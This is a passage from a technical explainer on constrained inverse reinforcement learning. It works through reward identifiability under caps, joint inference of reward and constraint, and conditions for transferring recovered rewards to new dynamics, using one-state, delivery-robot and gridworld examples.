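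The cap prevents the observer from telling whether the robot likes the shortcut, even if the observer knows that the detour and both actions in the bay earn nothing. Without a cap, that knowledge was enough to determine that the shortcut's reward was 2. With the cap, the formula gives −1.29 + 0.9α for any α ≥ 0, so the reward could be any number from −1.29 upwards.

In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's gridworld, a reward has 144 entries. Shaping leaves 36 dimensions free, and the two hazard zones add at most two one-sided directions. These added directions are few, but they determine how the expert would behave in the hazard zones if the caps were lifted.

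### One state, two actions and a cap of 3/4

Example 4.4 in the paper takes the one-state problem with rewards 0 and 2 and τ = 1, and caps the probability of the second action at 3/4. Without the cap, the expert would take that action with probability 0.88. Because the objective is concave, the expert's optimal policy under the cap is (1/4, 3/4).

The multiplier ξ must make an unconstrained agent choose with the same odds of 3 to 1. Under the soft-optimal rule, this means 2 − ξ = log 3, so ξ = 2 − log 3 ≈ 0.90.

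The two sides of strong duality match in this example. Under the cap, the expert earns 1.5 in reward and 0.56 in entropy, for a total of 2.06. An unconstrained agent with effective rewards (0, 1.10) achieves log(1 + 3) = 1.39, and adding the refund of 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.68 also gives 2.06 when the terms are summed before rounding.

As before, the observer can learn only the gap between the two rewards. The gradient of f at the expert's policy is (−0.39, 0.71), a gap of log 3 ≈ 1.10. Because the cap is active, adding any α ≥ 0 to the second reward still explains the policy. The explaining set therefore contains every reward whose gap is at least 1.10, including those with gaps of 2 (the true value), 5 and 500. Gaps below 1.10 are ruled out because an expert with a smaller gap would have chosen the second action less than 3/4 of the time even without the cap.

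If the cap were 0.95 instead, the constraint would be slack and would not affect reward recovery. The expert would choose the capped action with probability 0.88, the Lagrange multiplier would be zero, and the observer would recover the reward gap of 2 exactly from the odds.

An observer who knows Ψ, b and the exact μ can tell which case applies by comparing Ψᵀμ with b. With finite data, the comparison can be inconclusive. Suppose the cap is 0.9 and the expert took the second action in 88 of 100 observed choices. The standard error is about 0.03, so the expert may have preferred a probability below the cap, which would put the gap near 2, or the cap may have been binding, in which case the gap could be any value from log 9 ≈ 2.20 upwards.

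### Computing an explaining reward

Constrained IRL can search for an explaining reward by solving

min over r, max over feasible μ, of rᵀ(μ − μᴱ) − f(μ),

where μᴱ is the expert's occupancy measure. For each candidate reward, the inner problem finds the best policy that respects the constraints. Up to the constant f(μᴱ), the result is the amount by which that policy beats the expert. This margin is never negative, because the expert's own policy is feasible, and it is zero exactly when the expert is optimal for the candidate. Proposition 4.2 concludes that the minimizing rewards are the explaining rewards within whatever class the observer searches. If the class contains no explaining reward, the method returns one for which the expert is least suboptimal.

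In Example 4.4, the margin is 0.131 for a gap of 0, 0.037 for a gap of 0.5 and 0.001 for a gap of 1. It is zero for every gap from 1.10 upwards, so all of these gaps minimize the objective. Gradient descent that starts from equal rewards and takes small steps stops at 1.10, but a different starting point or step size could leave it at 5. Any of these gaps reproduces the expert's policy as long as the cap stays in place, because a strictly convex regularizer gives each reward a single optimal policy.

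In their experiments, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use an algorithm that takes one step at a time to improve the policy for the current effective reward, move the reward weights towards features that the expert collects more of than the policy does, and raise the penalty for any constraint that the policy violates. In a master's thesis aimed at real-world use, *Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chassagne (2023) studied two algorithms for the same problem, one based on stochastic gradient steps and one on the imitation learning method IQ-Learn, and judged the second promising.

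### What goes wrong when the observer ignores the cap

Because the constrained expert behaves like an unconstrained agent with a modified reward, an observer might ignore the constraint and run ordinary IRL. In Example 4.4, this returns a reward gap of 1.10. As long as the cap stays at 3/4, the recovered reward produces the right policy, whether or not the learner's model includes the cap. It also works under any tighter cap, because the new cap would bind for both the expert and the learner.

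Lifting the cap reveals the error. The learner still takes the second action 75% of the time, while the expert would take it 88% of the time. The learner scores 2.06 on the expert's objective and the expert scores 2.13, a loss of about 0.065.

| Gap the observer settles on | Second action, cap at 3/4 | Second action, no cap | Loss without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 (cap ignored) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.065 |
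| 2 (true reward) | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.100 |

Constrained IRL can validly return the reward in the last row, which does worse than the reward recovered by ignoring the cap. So accounting for the constraint does not by itself make the recovered reward safe to use without the constraint. It does keep the true reward among the candidates, whereas ordinary IRL excludes it. To identify the true reward, the observer needs further information, such as a restricted class of rewards or demonstrations under a looser cap.

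The loss is larger for the robot. Once the cap is removed, a learner using the reward recovered by ordinary IRL achieves a regularized value of 1.06, compared with 1.51 for the robot.

The effective reward can also transfer poorly to another building. If the observer recovers it, with a penalty of 3.65 per step in the bay, and uses it without a cap on the sticky floor, the learner spends only 8% of its time in the bay, although the operator's cap allows 20%.

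Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's gridworld experiment tests the comparison on a larger problem. The expert's reward is 0.5 in two cells and zero elsewhere. The learners receive the expert's exact occupancy measure and search over rewards on either the 20 boundary cells or all 36 cells. The shortfall is the loss in the regularized objective under the true reward.

| Method | Cells that may carry reward | Shortfall with the caps | Shortfall without the caps |
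|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained IRL | 20 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Constrained IRL | 36 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0017 |
| Unconstrained IRL | 20 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Unconstrained IRL | 36 | 0.010 | 0.59 |

When rewards are allowed only on the boundary, unconstrained IRL fails even under the original caps, because boundary rewards cannot reproduce the effect of a penalty on the hazard zones. When rewards are allowed on all cells, it can reproduce that effect and does much better until the caps are removed. The recovered reward then still includes the penalty, and the shortfall rises to 0.59.

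When constrained IRL searches over rewards on all cells, it reproduces the expert under the caps but performs slightly worse without them. This is expected because the set of rewards that explain the expert has extra directions. Restricting the search to the boundary cells excludes those directions, so constrained IRL then recovers the reward almost exactly.

One entry, a shortfall of 0.010 with the caps in place, doesn't fit the theory. Both the reward and the costs depend only on the cell, so the 36-cell class contains the effective reward, and Proposition 3.4 predicts no shortfall. The measured shortfall probably comes from the optimizer.

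### Forbidden actions and thresholds of zero

Many safety rules allow no violations. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, for example, requires a constraint function to stay at or below zero at every step. A CMDP can express such a rule with a cost of 1 on every forbidden state-action pair and a threshold of 0.

Whether such a rule meets the theorem's Slater condition depends on how one reads the condition. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour require the feasible set to have a non-empty relative interior, meaning the interior relative to the smallest flat space that contains the set. Every non-empty convex set meets this requirement as literally stated, including one that a zero threshold has shrunk to a single policy. But except for the result on exact transfer, their proofs also need a feasible occupancy measure in the interior of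 the regularizer's domain, which for entropy means a positive share of time on every state-action pair. A zero threshold rules that out, because no feasible policy spends any time on the forbidden pairs.

The theorem fails in the one-state example when the cap is 0. The only feasible policy then never takes the second action, so it is optimal for every reward and the explaining set contains all rewards. But the formula gives the empty set, because negative entropy has no subgradient at probability zero.

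The theorem can apply without strict slack in every constraint. For example, an operator could combine a cap and a floor to require the second action exactly 3/4 of the time. No policy then satisfies both limits strictly, but the single feasible policy uses both actions, so the theorem applies and correctly returns all rewards.

In the one-state example, the multiplier for a cap b is ξ = 2 − log(b/(1 − b)), which grows without bound as b approaches 0 and the soft case approaches the hard one. It is 0.90 at b = 3/4, 4.20 at 0.1, 6.60 at 0.01 and 8.91 at 0.001. For small b, each tenfold tightening adds about 2.3. No finite multiplier enforces b = 0, because a soft-optimal agent takes every action with positive probability, however large the finite penalty.

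The demonstrations become less informative as the constraint's multiplier rises. If the expert is limited to choosing the constrained action 1% of the time, its behavior shows only that the gap is at least log(0.01/0.99) ≈ −4.6, which rules out almost nothing.

Slater's condition bounds the Lagrange multipliers. Ying and colleagues bound each multiplier by the difference in value between the constrained optimum and a strictly feasible policy, divided by that policy's margin below the cap. In Example 4.4, the uniform policy's value is 0.37 below the optimum and its margin is 0.25, so the multiplier is at most 1.48. Its actual value is 0.90. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) also derives an explicit bound from the condition. As the threshold approaches the lowest attainable cost, the available margin shrinks to zero and the bound becomes uninformative.

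*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studies this limit for agents that must never enter a set of failure states, in finite environments with deterministic dynamics. Without entropy regularization, a large enough finite penalty makes the penalized problem equivalent to the constrained one. With it, no finite penalty makes them exactly equivalent, but the penalized policy comes arbitrarily close to the constrained policy as the penalty grows. Above some finite penalty, the two policies also have the same most likely action in each state. In the one-state example with the second action forbidden, the first action becomes the more likely one once the penalty exceeds 2.

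Under hard constraints, the entropy bonus in a state cannot exceed τ times the logarithm of the number of safe actions there. A state with one safe action offers no bonus, while a state with two offers up to 0.69 per visit at τ = 1. Massiani and colleagues show experimentally that entropy-regularized agents give up reward to stay away from constraint boundaries, and more so at higher temperatures. An observer who does not know which actions are forbidden could mistake an expert's avoidance of states near the boundary for a dislike of those states.

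One way to avoid a zero threshold is to use a small positive one. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does this because its neural network assigns every trajectory a positive cost, so no policy could meet a threshold of zero. The gridworld has a similar problem because a slip can move the agent from any cell to a neighbouring one, and so eventually into a hazard zone, under any policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use small positive thresholds and confirm with a linear-programming solver that some policy satisfies them.

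If a zero threshold is feasible, the observer can instead delete the forbidden actions from the model, along with any action that leads to a state from which the agent cannot avoid a violation. The remaining problem has no constraint, so the formula τ log π + U_P applies to the remaining state-action pairs, while the rewards of the deleted pairs can take any value. If a robot must never enter the bay, its only remaining option is the detour in the aisle, so the demonstrations contain no information about the reward.

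## When the reward and the constraint are both unknown

When the observer knows the constraint, an active cap adds one unknown to reward recovery, the cap's multiplier. But an observer who must also infer the constraint cannot rule out any reward by watching one entropy-regularized expert in one environment, because for every reward there is some constraint that makes the observed behaviour optimal.

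In their survey, Liu and colleagues note that infinitely many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same trajectories, and that inferring both at once compounds two problems that are each ambiguous on their own. For an entropy-regularized expert, the full set of combinations follows from Corollary 4.10 of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023). They state the corollary for a known constraint, but it holds for every constraint the expert satisfies, so the observer can apply it to each of them.

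### The joint explaining set

Suppose the expert's policy π uses every action and has occupancy measure μ. A candidate explanation consists of a reward r, a cost c and a threshold b. It explains the expert in exactly two cases:

- the cap is slack, so cᵀμ < b, and r = τ log π + (E − γP)v for some function v of the state;
- the cap is active, so cᵀμ = b, and r = τ log π + (E − γP)v + ξc for some v and some ξ ≥ 0.

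The expert's behaviour determines only the effective reward r − ξc, up to potential shaping. Any cost c is therefore consistent with that behaviour, with a suitable choice of r. If the constraint is active, the threshold must equal the expert's expected cost under c.

The corollary needs a feasible policy that spends a positive share of time on every state-action pair, and here the expert's own policy is one. An elementary argument also shows that every combination of the active kind works. The effective reward is τ log π plus shaping, so μ is the best of all occupancy measures for it. Any other measure μ′ that respects the cap then satisfies

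rᵀμ′ − f(μ′) = (r − ξc)ᵀμ′ − f(μ′) + ξcᵀμ′ ≤ (r − ξc)ᵀμ − f(μ) + ξb = rᵀμ − f(μ).

The inequality uses the optimality of μ for the first part and the cap for the second. The last step uses cᵀμ = b.

No reward is ruled out, because any r is consistent with the expert's behavior when c = r − τ log π, ξ = 1 and b = cᵀμ. For example, a reward of zero everywhere gives the cost −τ log π, which is high for actions the expert rarely takes. The threshold is then τ times the average entropy of the expert's choices. An agent that maximizes only entropy, but must keep this cost at or below the threshold, behaves exactly like the expert. Setting ξ = 0 shows that no cost is ruled out either.

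The number of constraints is just as uncertain. An expert with several active constraints, with costs Ψ, thresholds b and multipliers ξ, behaves like an expert with one constraint, with cost Ψξ and threshold ξᵀb. A driver who respects limits on both speed and lane changes could therefore behave the same as one who respects a single limit on a weighted sum of the two.

In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's gridworld, a reward and one cost together have 288 entries. The reward-cost pairs that are consistent with the expert's policy and have an active cap form a 181-dimensional set. The cost accounts for 144 of these dimensions, shaping for 36 and the multiplier for one. Even perfect knowledge of the policy removes only 107 of the 288 dimensions.

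### Changes that make no difference

Part of this freedom is harmless, because different costs and thresholds can allow exactly the same policies.

| Change | New cost | New threshold | Still harmless under new dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant k | c + k | b + k | yes |
| Rescale by κ > 0 | κc | κb | yes |
| Shape the cost with a function w | c + (E − γP)w | b + (1 − γ)ν₀ᵀw | not in general |

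Adding a constant k to the cost works because every occupancy measure sums to one, so every policy's cost rises by k. Rescaling the cost multiplies both sides of the constraint by the same number and divides the Lagrange multiplier by it. Shaping adds the same amount to every policy's total cost, as it does to the total reward.

Because of these changes, some common conventions for the cost carry no information. An observer can make any cost non-negative by adding a constant, then bring it below any bound by rescaling. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) use rescaling to fix the threshold in advance and learn only the cost function, and they point out that this loses nothing as long as the cost function can take arbitrary values.

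The delivery robot example shows why shaping the cost is harmless only under the original dynamics. Shaping with w = 0 in the aisle and w = −1 in the bay turns the operator's cost of 1 per step in the bay into a cost of 0.9 per shortcut, and leaves the cap at 0.2. In the original building, the two constraints allow the same policies because every shortcut leads to exactly one step in the bay. On the sticky floor, one shortcut can lead to several steps in the bay, so the shaped constraint would let the robot spend 36% of its time there.

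### Moving weight between the reward and the constraint

The harmful ambiguity is in the multiplier. Given any explanation with an active cap, the observer can add δc to the reward and raise the multiplier by δ without changing what the agent does, because the larger penalty cancels the agent's stronger preference for costly behaviour.

The one-state example has a true reward gap of 2 and a cap of 3/4 on the second action. The damage appears when the operator raises the cap to 0.9.

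| Reward gap | Multiplier at the 3/4 cap | Second action, cap at 3/4 | Second action, cap at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 (true) | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 3.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

All three rows fit the original data perfectly. Under the new cap, the expert would take the second action 88% of the time, which is below the limit. The observer who settled on 1.10 predicts no change, and the one who settled on 5 predicts that the expert will reach the limit of 90%. Acting on the first prediction lowers the true regularized objective by 0.065, the same loss as without any cap. Acting on the second lowers it by only 0.002, because 90% happens to be close to 88%.

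In the table, the observer knows that the cap applies to the second action. Without that knowledge, the observer cannot even tell which action the expert prefers. Suppose the expert prefers the first action by a gap of 1, and a rule caps the first action at 1/4. Without the rule, the expert would take the second action 27% of the time, but the rule raises this to 75%, as in the data.

Two robots with different rewards and constraints can also behave the same way. Suppose each shortcut has a reward of −3 and the operator requires the robot to spend at least a fifth of its time in the bay. Written as a cap, this requirement gives each step in the bay a cost of −1 and sets the threshold at −0.2. The multiplier is 1.90, and the robot takes the shortcut with probability 0.28, the same as the robot that earns 2 per shortcut under a cap. If the operator lifts both rules, this probability rises to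 0.78 for the robot that earns 2 and falls to 0.08 for the robot with a reward of −3.

Liu and colleagues give an example in which the task changes instead of the limit. A traveller has a path worth 10 that passes through a certain state and another worth 9 that avoids it, and always chooses the second. An observer could conclude that the state is forbidden, or that entering it carries a penalty greater than 1, such as 1.5. Now suppose the second path drops in value to 8. A traveller forbidden from entering the state would still take that path, but one facing the penalty would switch to the first, which is worth 8.5 after the deduction. Liu and colleagues conclude that constraints and penalties generalize differently. The original trips do not contain the facts about the expert needed to determine which explanation is right.

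### What a known reward settles

Most work on constraint inference avoids this problem by assuming that the observer knows the reward. Gaurav and colleagues explain that it is hard to tell whether a demonstrated behaviour obeys a constraint, maximizes a reward or does both. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes both this assumption and the usual preference for the smallest set of constraints to identifiability. The assumption remains common. For example, *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) assumes observable rewards and unobservable costs.

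For an entropy-regularized expert under one active cap, a known reward is enough to identify the cost up to the harmless changes. The formula for the active case, solved for the cost, gives

ξc = r − τ log π − (E − γP)v,

so the observer knows c up to its scale and shaping. An equivalent statement uses advantages. Let V be the expert's regularized value under r, and Vᶜ its expected discounted cost. Define

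Aʳ = r − τ log π − (E − γP)V and Aᶜ = c − (E − γP)Vᶜ.

The reward advantage Aʳ and the cost advantage Aᶜ measure how much an action adds to the expert's value and to its cost, compared with the expert's average in that state. The difference Aʳ − ξAᶜ is a shaping term whose average over the expert's actions is zero in every state. Only the zero shaping term has this property, so Aʳ = ξAᶜ for every state-action pair.

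In the robot example, the reward advantages are proportional to the cost advantages. In the aisle, the detour has a reward advantage of −0.73 and a cost advantage of −0.20, while the shortcut has 1.90 and 0.52. The ratio is 3.65 for both actions, which is the multiplier of the cap. In the bay, all the advantages are zero. An observer who knows that the shortcut earns a reward of 2 can therefore work out its cost relative to the detour's. If all the reward advantages were zero, no cap would affect the behaviour, and the demonstrations would give no information about the cost of any slack constraint.

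An observer who assumes the wrong reward infers the wrong constraint, and the error doesn't show up in the fit. For example, if the observer believes that the shortcut's reward is −3, the same calculation reverses the sign of the cost, and the observer infers a minimum time in the bay instead of the operator's cap.

Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the corresponding set for a different kind of expert. Their feasible cost set contains the costs that make the expert's policy optimal for a known reward, restricted to those that penalize as few state-action pairs as possible. They assume either a hard constraint or a soft constraint with a deterministic expert. Their experts have no entropy bonus. Lemma 4.4 states that a cost is feasible exactly when

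c = ζAʳ + (E − γP)Vᶜ,

where Aʳ is now the ordinary advantage, without entropy. The first term raises the cost of actions that would earn more than the expert's, because only a constraint can explain why the expert passed them up. The weight ζ is non-negative and can differ from pair to pair. The second term is the cost's shaping, which vanishes under a hard constraint.

The entropy-regularized formula has the same form, with 1/ξ in place of ζ, but 1/ξ is a single number for the whole problem. A deterministic expert who refuses two tempting actions shows only that both have too high a cost, not which cost is higher, so each action gets its own weight. An entropy-regularized expert takes each action some of the time, and we can infer their relative costs from how often it does so.

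Yue and colleagues exclude random experts under a soft cap because, without further information, the observer knows only the average cost of the expert's actions in a state, not the cost of each one. The entropy model supplies that information through a strong assumption about how the expert randomizes, and if the assumption is wrong, the inferred costs are wrong too.

Even with the right reward, a method can match the expert's behaviour and still learn a poor constraint. The idealized algorithm of Gaurav and colleagues alternates between finding the best policy under the current cost function and raising the cost of the policies found so far, while keeping the expert's cost below the threshold. They prove that it converges to the expert's policy when the optimal policy is unique, and explain that this happens because the cost function eventually makes all other behaviour infeasible. Such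 a constraint would also forbid safe behaviour that the expert had no reason to show.

### Dividing an inferred reward into task and constraint

Other methods infer both the reward and the constraint, and restrict the form each can take. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, first learn one overall reward that explains the demonstrations, as ordinary IRL does. They then split it into a task reward and a residual, and treat the negative of the residual as the cost. To choose the split, they search a hand-picked space of task rewards for the one whose policy is closest in Kullback-Leibler divergence to the policy of the overall reward. In effect, this attributes as much of the behaviour as possible to the task reward and the rest to the constraint.

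The result depends on the hand-picked space of task rewards. In the one-state example, the overall reward has a gap of 1.10. If the space contains every possible gap, the task reward accounts for the whole gap and the method finds no constraint. If the space contains only gaps of 0 and 2, their divergences are 0.144 and 0.053, so the method picks the true gap of 2 and assigns a cost of 0.90 to the second action. In the tray-carrying task, the object on the tray must not tilt more than 15 degrees, and the task features are the positions of the tray and the goal. Those features cannot express tilt, so the cost has to capture any preference for upright objects.

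Jang and colleagues set the threshold to the highest cost of any state-action pair in the demonstrations. This suits a limit that applies at every step, such as the one on tilt, but not a cap on average cost. In the one-state example, the threshold would be 0.90, although the expert's average cost is 0.68. A learner with a gap of 2 would then take the second action 88% of the time instead of the permitted 75%.

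Liu and colleagues describe a method by Park and colleagues (2019) that restricts the reward even more. It divides each trajectory into segments and rewards each segment only for reaching one goal state. Any detour on the way to the goal must then come from a constraint.

Liu and Zhu (2022), in *Distributed Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Systems*, estimate both the reward and the constraint by maximum likelihood. Several learners, each with some of the demonstrations, cooperate to explain the behavior of a team of experts. The reward and the cost are weighted sums of features that the learners choose. The constraint is hard, so any positive weight on a cost feature forbids the same state-action pairs, and the learners therefore restrict those weights to between 0 and 1. For each choice of cost weights, an inner problem finds the most random policy that matches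 the experts' average reward features and estimated cost. An outer problem adjusts the cost weights to make the demonstrations as likely as possible.

Their theorem guarantees that the learners come to agree and approach stationary points of the likelihood, where no small change in the weights improves it to first order. It does not guarantee that they recover the true reward and constraint.

In *Learning Multi-agent Behaviors from Distributed and Streaming Demonstrations* (2023), Liu and Zhu allow non-linear rewards but keep the cost linear, because non-linear costs can make the problem ill-defined. They adjust the reward in the outer problem and prove that, for any reward, the inner problem has exactly one solution for the cost weights.

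Even if each reward has a unique cost, many reward-cost pairs can fit the demonstrations equally well. Suppose the learner applies this formulation to the one-state example, with a cost feature that marks the second action. For any reward gap, the inner problem finds the multiplier that makes the policy take this action 75% of the time. The likelihood is therefore the same for every gap, and the gap the algorithm returns depends on where it starts.

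Linear features can remove the ambiguity if they are different enough. Let the reward be Φw and the cost be Φᶜω. When the cap is active, the expert's policy then gives the linear equations

Φw − Φᶜ(ξω) − (E − γP)v = τ log π.

If all the columns of Φ, Φᶜ and E − γP are linearly independent, the equations have only one solution, so the observer recovers the reward weights exactly and the cost weights up to scale.

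Using different features for the reward and the cost is not enough to pass the test. In the robot's problem, shaping turns a reward for shortcuts into a multiple of a cost for time in the bay, so the columns are dependent and the test fails. A cost on just one of the two actions in the bay would pass. Capping that cost would make the robot favour the other action there, which a reward for shortcuts never does.

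### Why hard constraints are easier

The joint problem is much less ambiguous when the constraint forbids certain actions outright. An entropy-regularized expert gives positive probability to every action that cannot lead to a violation, so any action it never takes must be forbidden or risk a later violation. An observer who knows the exact policy can therefore identify these actions and remove them, as if the constraint were known. This does not work under a soft cap, because the expert still takes the costly actions, only less often.

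With finite data, the observer cannot be sure that an unseen action has probability zero. An action that the expert takes 1% of the time has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 visits to the state. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) illustrates the problem on a 6 × 6 grid, with ten trajectories from an expert who prefers grass and ten from one who prefers rocks. Its algorithm treats every state that neither expert visited as a candidate constraint, repeatedly adds the one that most increases the likelihood of the demonstrations, and stops when the gain becomes too small. It correctly marked the water tiles as forbidden, but also marked several ordinary tiles off both experts' routes.

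More demonstrations would correct those errors, but they would not distinguish a forbidden state from one that inevitably leads to it, since a careful expert avoids both. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that constraint inference approximates the larger set of all states from which failure is unavoidable, and that this makes the learned constraint harder to transfer.

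## What exact transfer to new dynamics and thresholds requires

All rewards that explain the expert's demonstrations lead to the expert's behaviour in the environment where the observer watched it, but they can lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove that the observer must recover the reward up to a constant to guarantee the same behaviour under all nearby dynamics and all thresholds. Demonstrations from one environment are never enough for this unless the observer already knows something about the reward.

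### A definition of exact transfer

Let P₀ and b₀ be the dynamics and thresholds under which the observer watched the expert, and let 𝒫 and ℬ be sets of new dynamics and thresholds. Under Definition 4.11, IRL generalizes to 𝒫 and ℬ if any two rewards recovered under P₀ and b₀ have the same optimal occupancy measure for every P in 𝒫 and every b in ℬ. The true reward is among the recovered ones, so generalization requires every recovered reward to lead to the expert's behaviour in each new environment.

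The definition applies to every reward in the explaining set, so returning one good reward by luck is not enough. It also requires identical behaviour, even when a difference would cause only a small loss. In the one-state example, IRL does not generalize from the cap of 3/4 to the uncapped problem, because the reward gaps that explain the expert under the cap lead to different behaviours without it.

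### Only a constant may remain unknown

Theorem 4.12 assumes a strictly convex and steep regularizer, such as entropy, and a reward class that contains the true reward r_E. It also assumes Slater's condition. The proof uses the strict form of this condition, in which some policy spends a positive share of time on every state-action pair and keeps every constrained cost strictly below its threshold. Under these assumptions, for any neighbourhood of P₀, however small, IRL generalizes to all dynamics in that neighbourhood and to all thresholds if and only if every recovered reward equals r_E plus a constant.

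A recovered reward that differs from r_E only by a constant always transfers, because adding a constant to the reward never changes the optimal policy. For the converse, the proof raises the thresholds until no constraint can bind. The rewards that lead to the same behaviour as r_E under dynamics P are then exactly r_E + U_P, where U_P is the shaping subspace of P. A recovered reward that transfers to several dynamics must therefore differ from r_E by an element of all their shaping subspaces. It then suffices to find two dynamics near P₀ whose shaping subspaces share only the constants.

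With n states, each shaping subspace has dimension n, so the dimension of the overlap is

2n − rank[E − γP₁, E − γP₂].

Every shaping subspace contains the constants, so the rank is at most 2n − 1, and it reaches this value exactly when the two subspaces share only the constants. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a pair of dynamics that reaches it, with the states arranged in a row. Under the first dynamics, one action leaves the state unchanged and another moves one place along the row. Under the second, the two actions swap roles.

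These dynamics may be far from P₀, so the proof mixes a little of each into dynamics close to P₀. The rank is 2n − 1 whenever a certain determinant, which is a polynomial in the mixing weight, is nonzero. The determinant is nonzero at full weight, so it has only finitely many roots, and arbitrarily small weights keep the rank at 2n − 1. The same argument shows that such pairs are dense, meaning that any two dynamics lie arbitrarily close to a pair with this property.

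For the delivery robot, a slightly sticky floor is enough to leave the old and new subspaces sharing only the constants. Shaping with v = 0 in the aisle and v = 1 in the bay changes the shortcut's reward by −0.9 and the reward of a step in the bay by 1. If the floor holds the robot in the bay for another step with any probability q > 0, the second change becomes 1 − 0.9q.

Corollary 4.13 covers an observer who allows every possible reward. With two or more states, the shaping subspace under P₀ has at least two dimensions, and the constants span only one. IRL then never generalizes to a neighbourhood of P₀ and all thresholds, even with unlimited demonstrations and no binding cap.

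*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a more negative result for rewards that may also depend on the next state. Any true reward has a counterpart that is indistinguishable from it in training but takes any chosen value at the state-action pairs where the new dynamics differ. Suppose every shortcut in the original building ends in the bay. Training then does not constrain the reward for a shortcut that ends back in the aisle, but that reward matters in a building where a door sometimes turns the robot back. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem covers rewards that depend only on the state and action, and they note that it does not extend immediately to this case.

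### How much the theorem asks for

Few operators need exact transfer to every threshold. The proof uses only thresholds loose enough to make every constraint inactive, so the result depends on requiring that the reward also work without constraints. An observer who needs only weaker transfer can manage with less knowledge.

| New environments | How far the observer must know the reward |
|---|---|
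| Same dynamics, one cap, same or tighter threshold | Any explaining reward will do |
| Same dynamics, every threshold | Up to potential shaping |
| All nearby dynamics, every threshold | Up to a constant |

The first row holds because the multiplier ξ can only rise as the operator tightens a single cap. Every explaining reward has the form r_E + αc plus shaping, with α ≥ −ξ. Under a tighter cap with multiplier ξ′ ≥ ξ, the explaining reward's multiplier ξ′ + α is still non-negative, so it gives the same policy as r_E. In the one-state example, when the cap drops from 3/4 to 0.6, every explaining reward gives a policy that takes the second action 60% of the time. With several caps this can fail, because tightening one may make another slack.

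If the old multiplier is positive, loosening the cap changes the expert's behaviour but not that of a learner with the effective reward, so the two no longer agree.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that, for an unrestricted reward class, a neighbourhood of b₀ could replace the full set of thresholds, but they leave the proof open. The robot example supports this, since it needs no new threshold. With the cap still at 0.2, on a floor that holds the robot in the bay 1% of the time, the robot spends 20% of its time there under the true reward and 19.9% under the effective reward.

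That difference is tiny, which is the main reason not to read the theorem as a prediction of practical failure. Without a cap, the rewards of 2 per shortcut and 2.22 per step in the bay give shortcut probabilities of 0.779 and 0.781 on the floor with 1% stickiness, compared with 0.73 and 0.85 at 50%. The theorem rules out perfect agreement in both cases, so distinguishing the harmless case from the harmful one requires a bound on the loss.

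Lazzati and Metelli consider an observer who must act without knowing the expert's reward. The observer looks for a policy for new dynamics that stays within a new cost budget and loses as little as possible under that reward. Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods by whether they plan for an arbitrary reward that explains the expert's behavior, the worst such reward, or the average. Their own method uses the average, which amounts to imitating the expert, and is meant for experts without a cost budget. If the expert had a budget, the method would carry it over to the new problem.

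### Restricting the reward class

The alternative is to rule out most rewards before looking at the data. Suppose the observer knows that the reward is a weighted sum of given features, the columns of a matrix Φ. Let Ξ = [E − γP₀, Ψ] collect the directions that demonstrations may fail to reveal, which are the shaping directions and the cost columns. Proposition 4.14 states that, under the assumptions of the theorem, the observer recovers r_E exactly if

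rank[Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ.

The rank condition means that no nonzero reward in the class is a combination of shaping and costs. Two rewards that explain the same expert differ by shaping plus a combination of cost columns. If both are in the class, their difference is also a weighted sum of the features, so by the rank condition it must be zero. The recovered reward therefore transfers to all dynamics and thresholds, including those far from the original.

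Without a cap, the class of reward functions that reward only the robot's shortcut passes the test, and the observer recovers the true value of 2. Adding the cap makes this class fail, because shaping and the cost together produce every reward function that gives the two actions in the bay the same reward. Only a class that rewards choosing one bay action over the other can pass, and such a class cannot represent a reward for the shortcut.

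Larger problems allow more features. A class with d independent features can pass only if d is at most the number of state-action pairs minus the rank of Ξ. The limit is one feature for the robot and 106 for Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's gridworld, which has 144 state-action pairs.

The test is sufficient but not necessary. The constants lie in the shaping subspace, so any class that contains them fails the test, even though an unknown constant does not prevent exact transfer. Fixing one entry of the reward at zero avoids this problem. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) instead treats classes with and without the constants as separate cases in its test for linear features with two experts. The matrix Ξ also includes the costs of slack caps, and an observer who knows which caps are slack can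 drop their columns.

A more serious limit is that the test assumes the true reward belongs to the chosen class. In the uncapped building, the class in which only the shortcut is rewarded and the class in which only time in the bay is rewarded both pass, although the rewards they return disagree on the sticky floor. The rank condition guarantees a unique answer within a class, but only outside knowledge can establish that the class is right. The observer must also know P₀ and Ψ to compute the ranks. Exactness matters too, since Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show in later work that passing a related test for two experts does not prevent large losses when the recovered reward explains them only approximately.

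### Rewards that depend only on the state

A common restriction is that the reward depends on where the agent is and not on what it does there. Cao and colleagues give an exact condition for an unconstrained expert. Let P_a be the transition matrix under action a. The expert's policy is consistent with some state-only reward exactly when a function v solves

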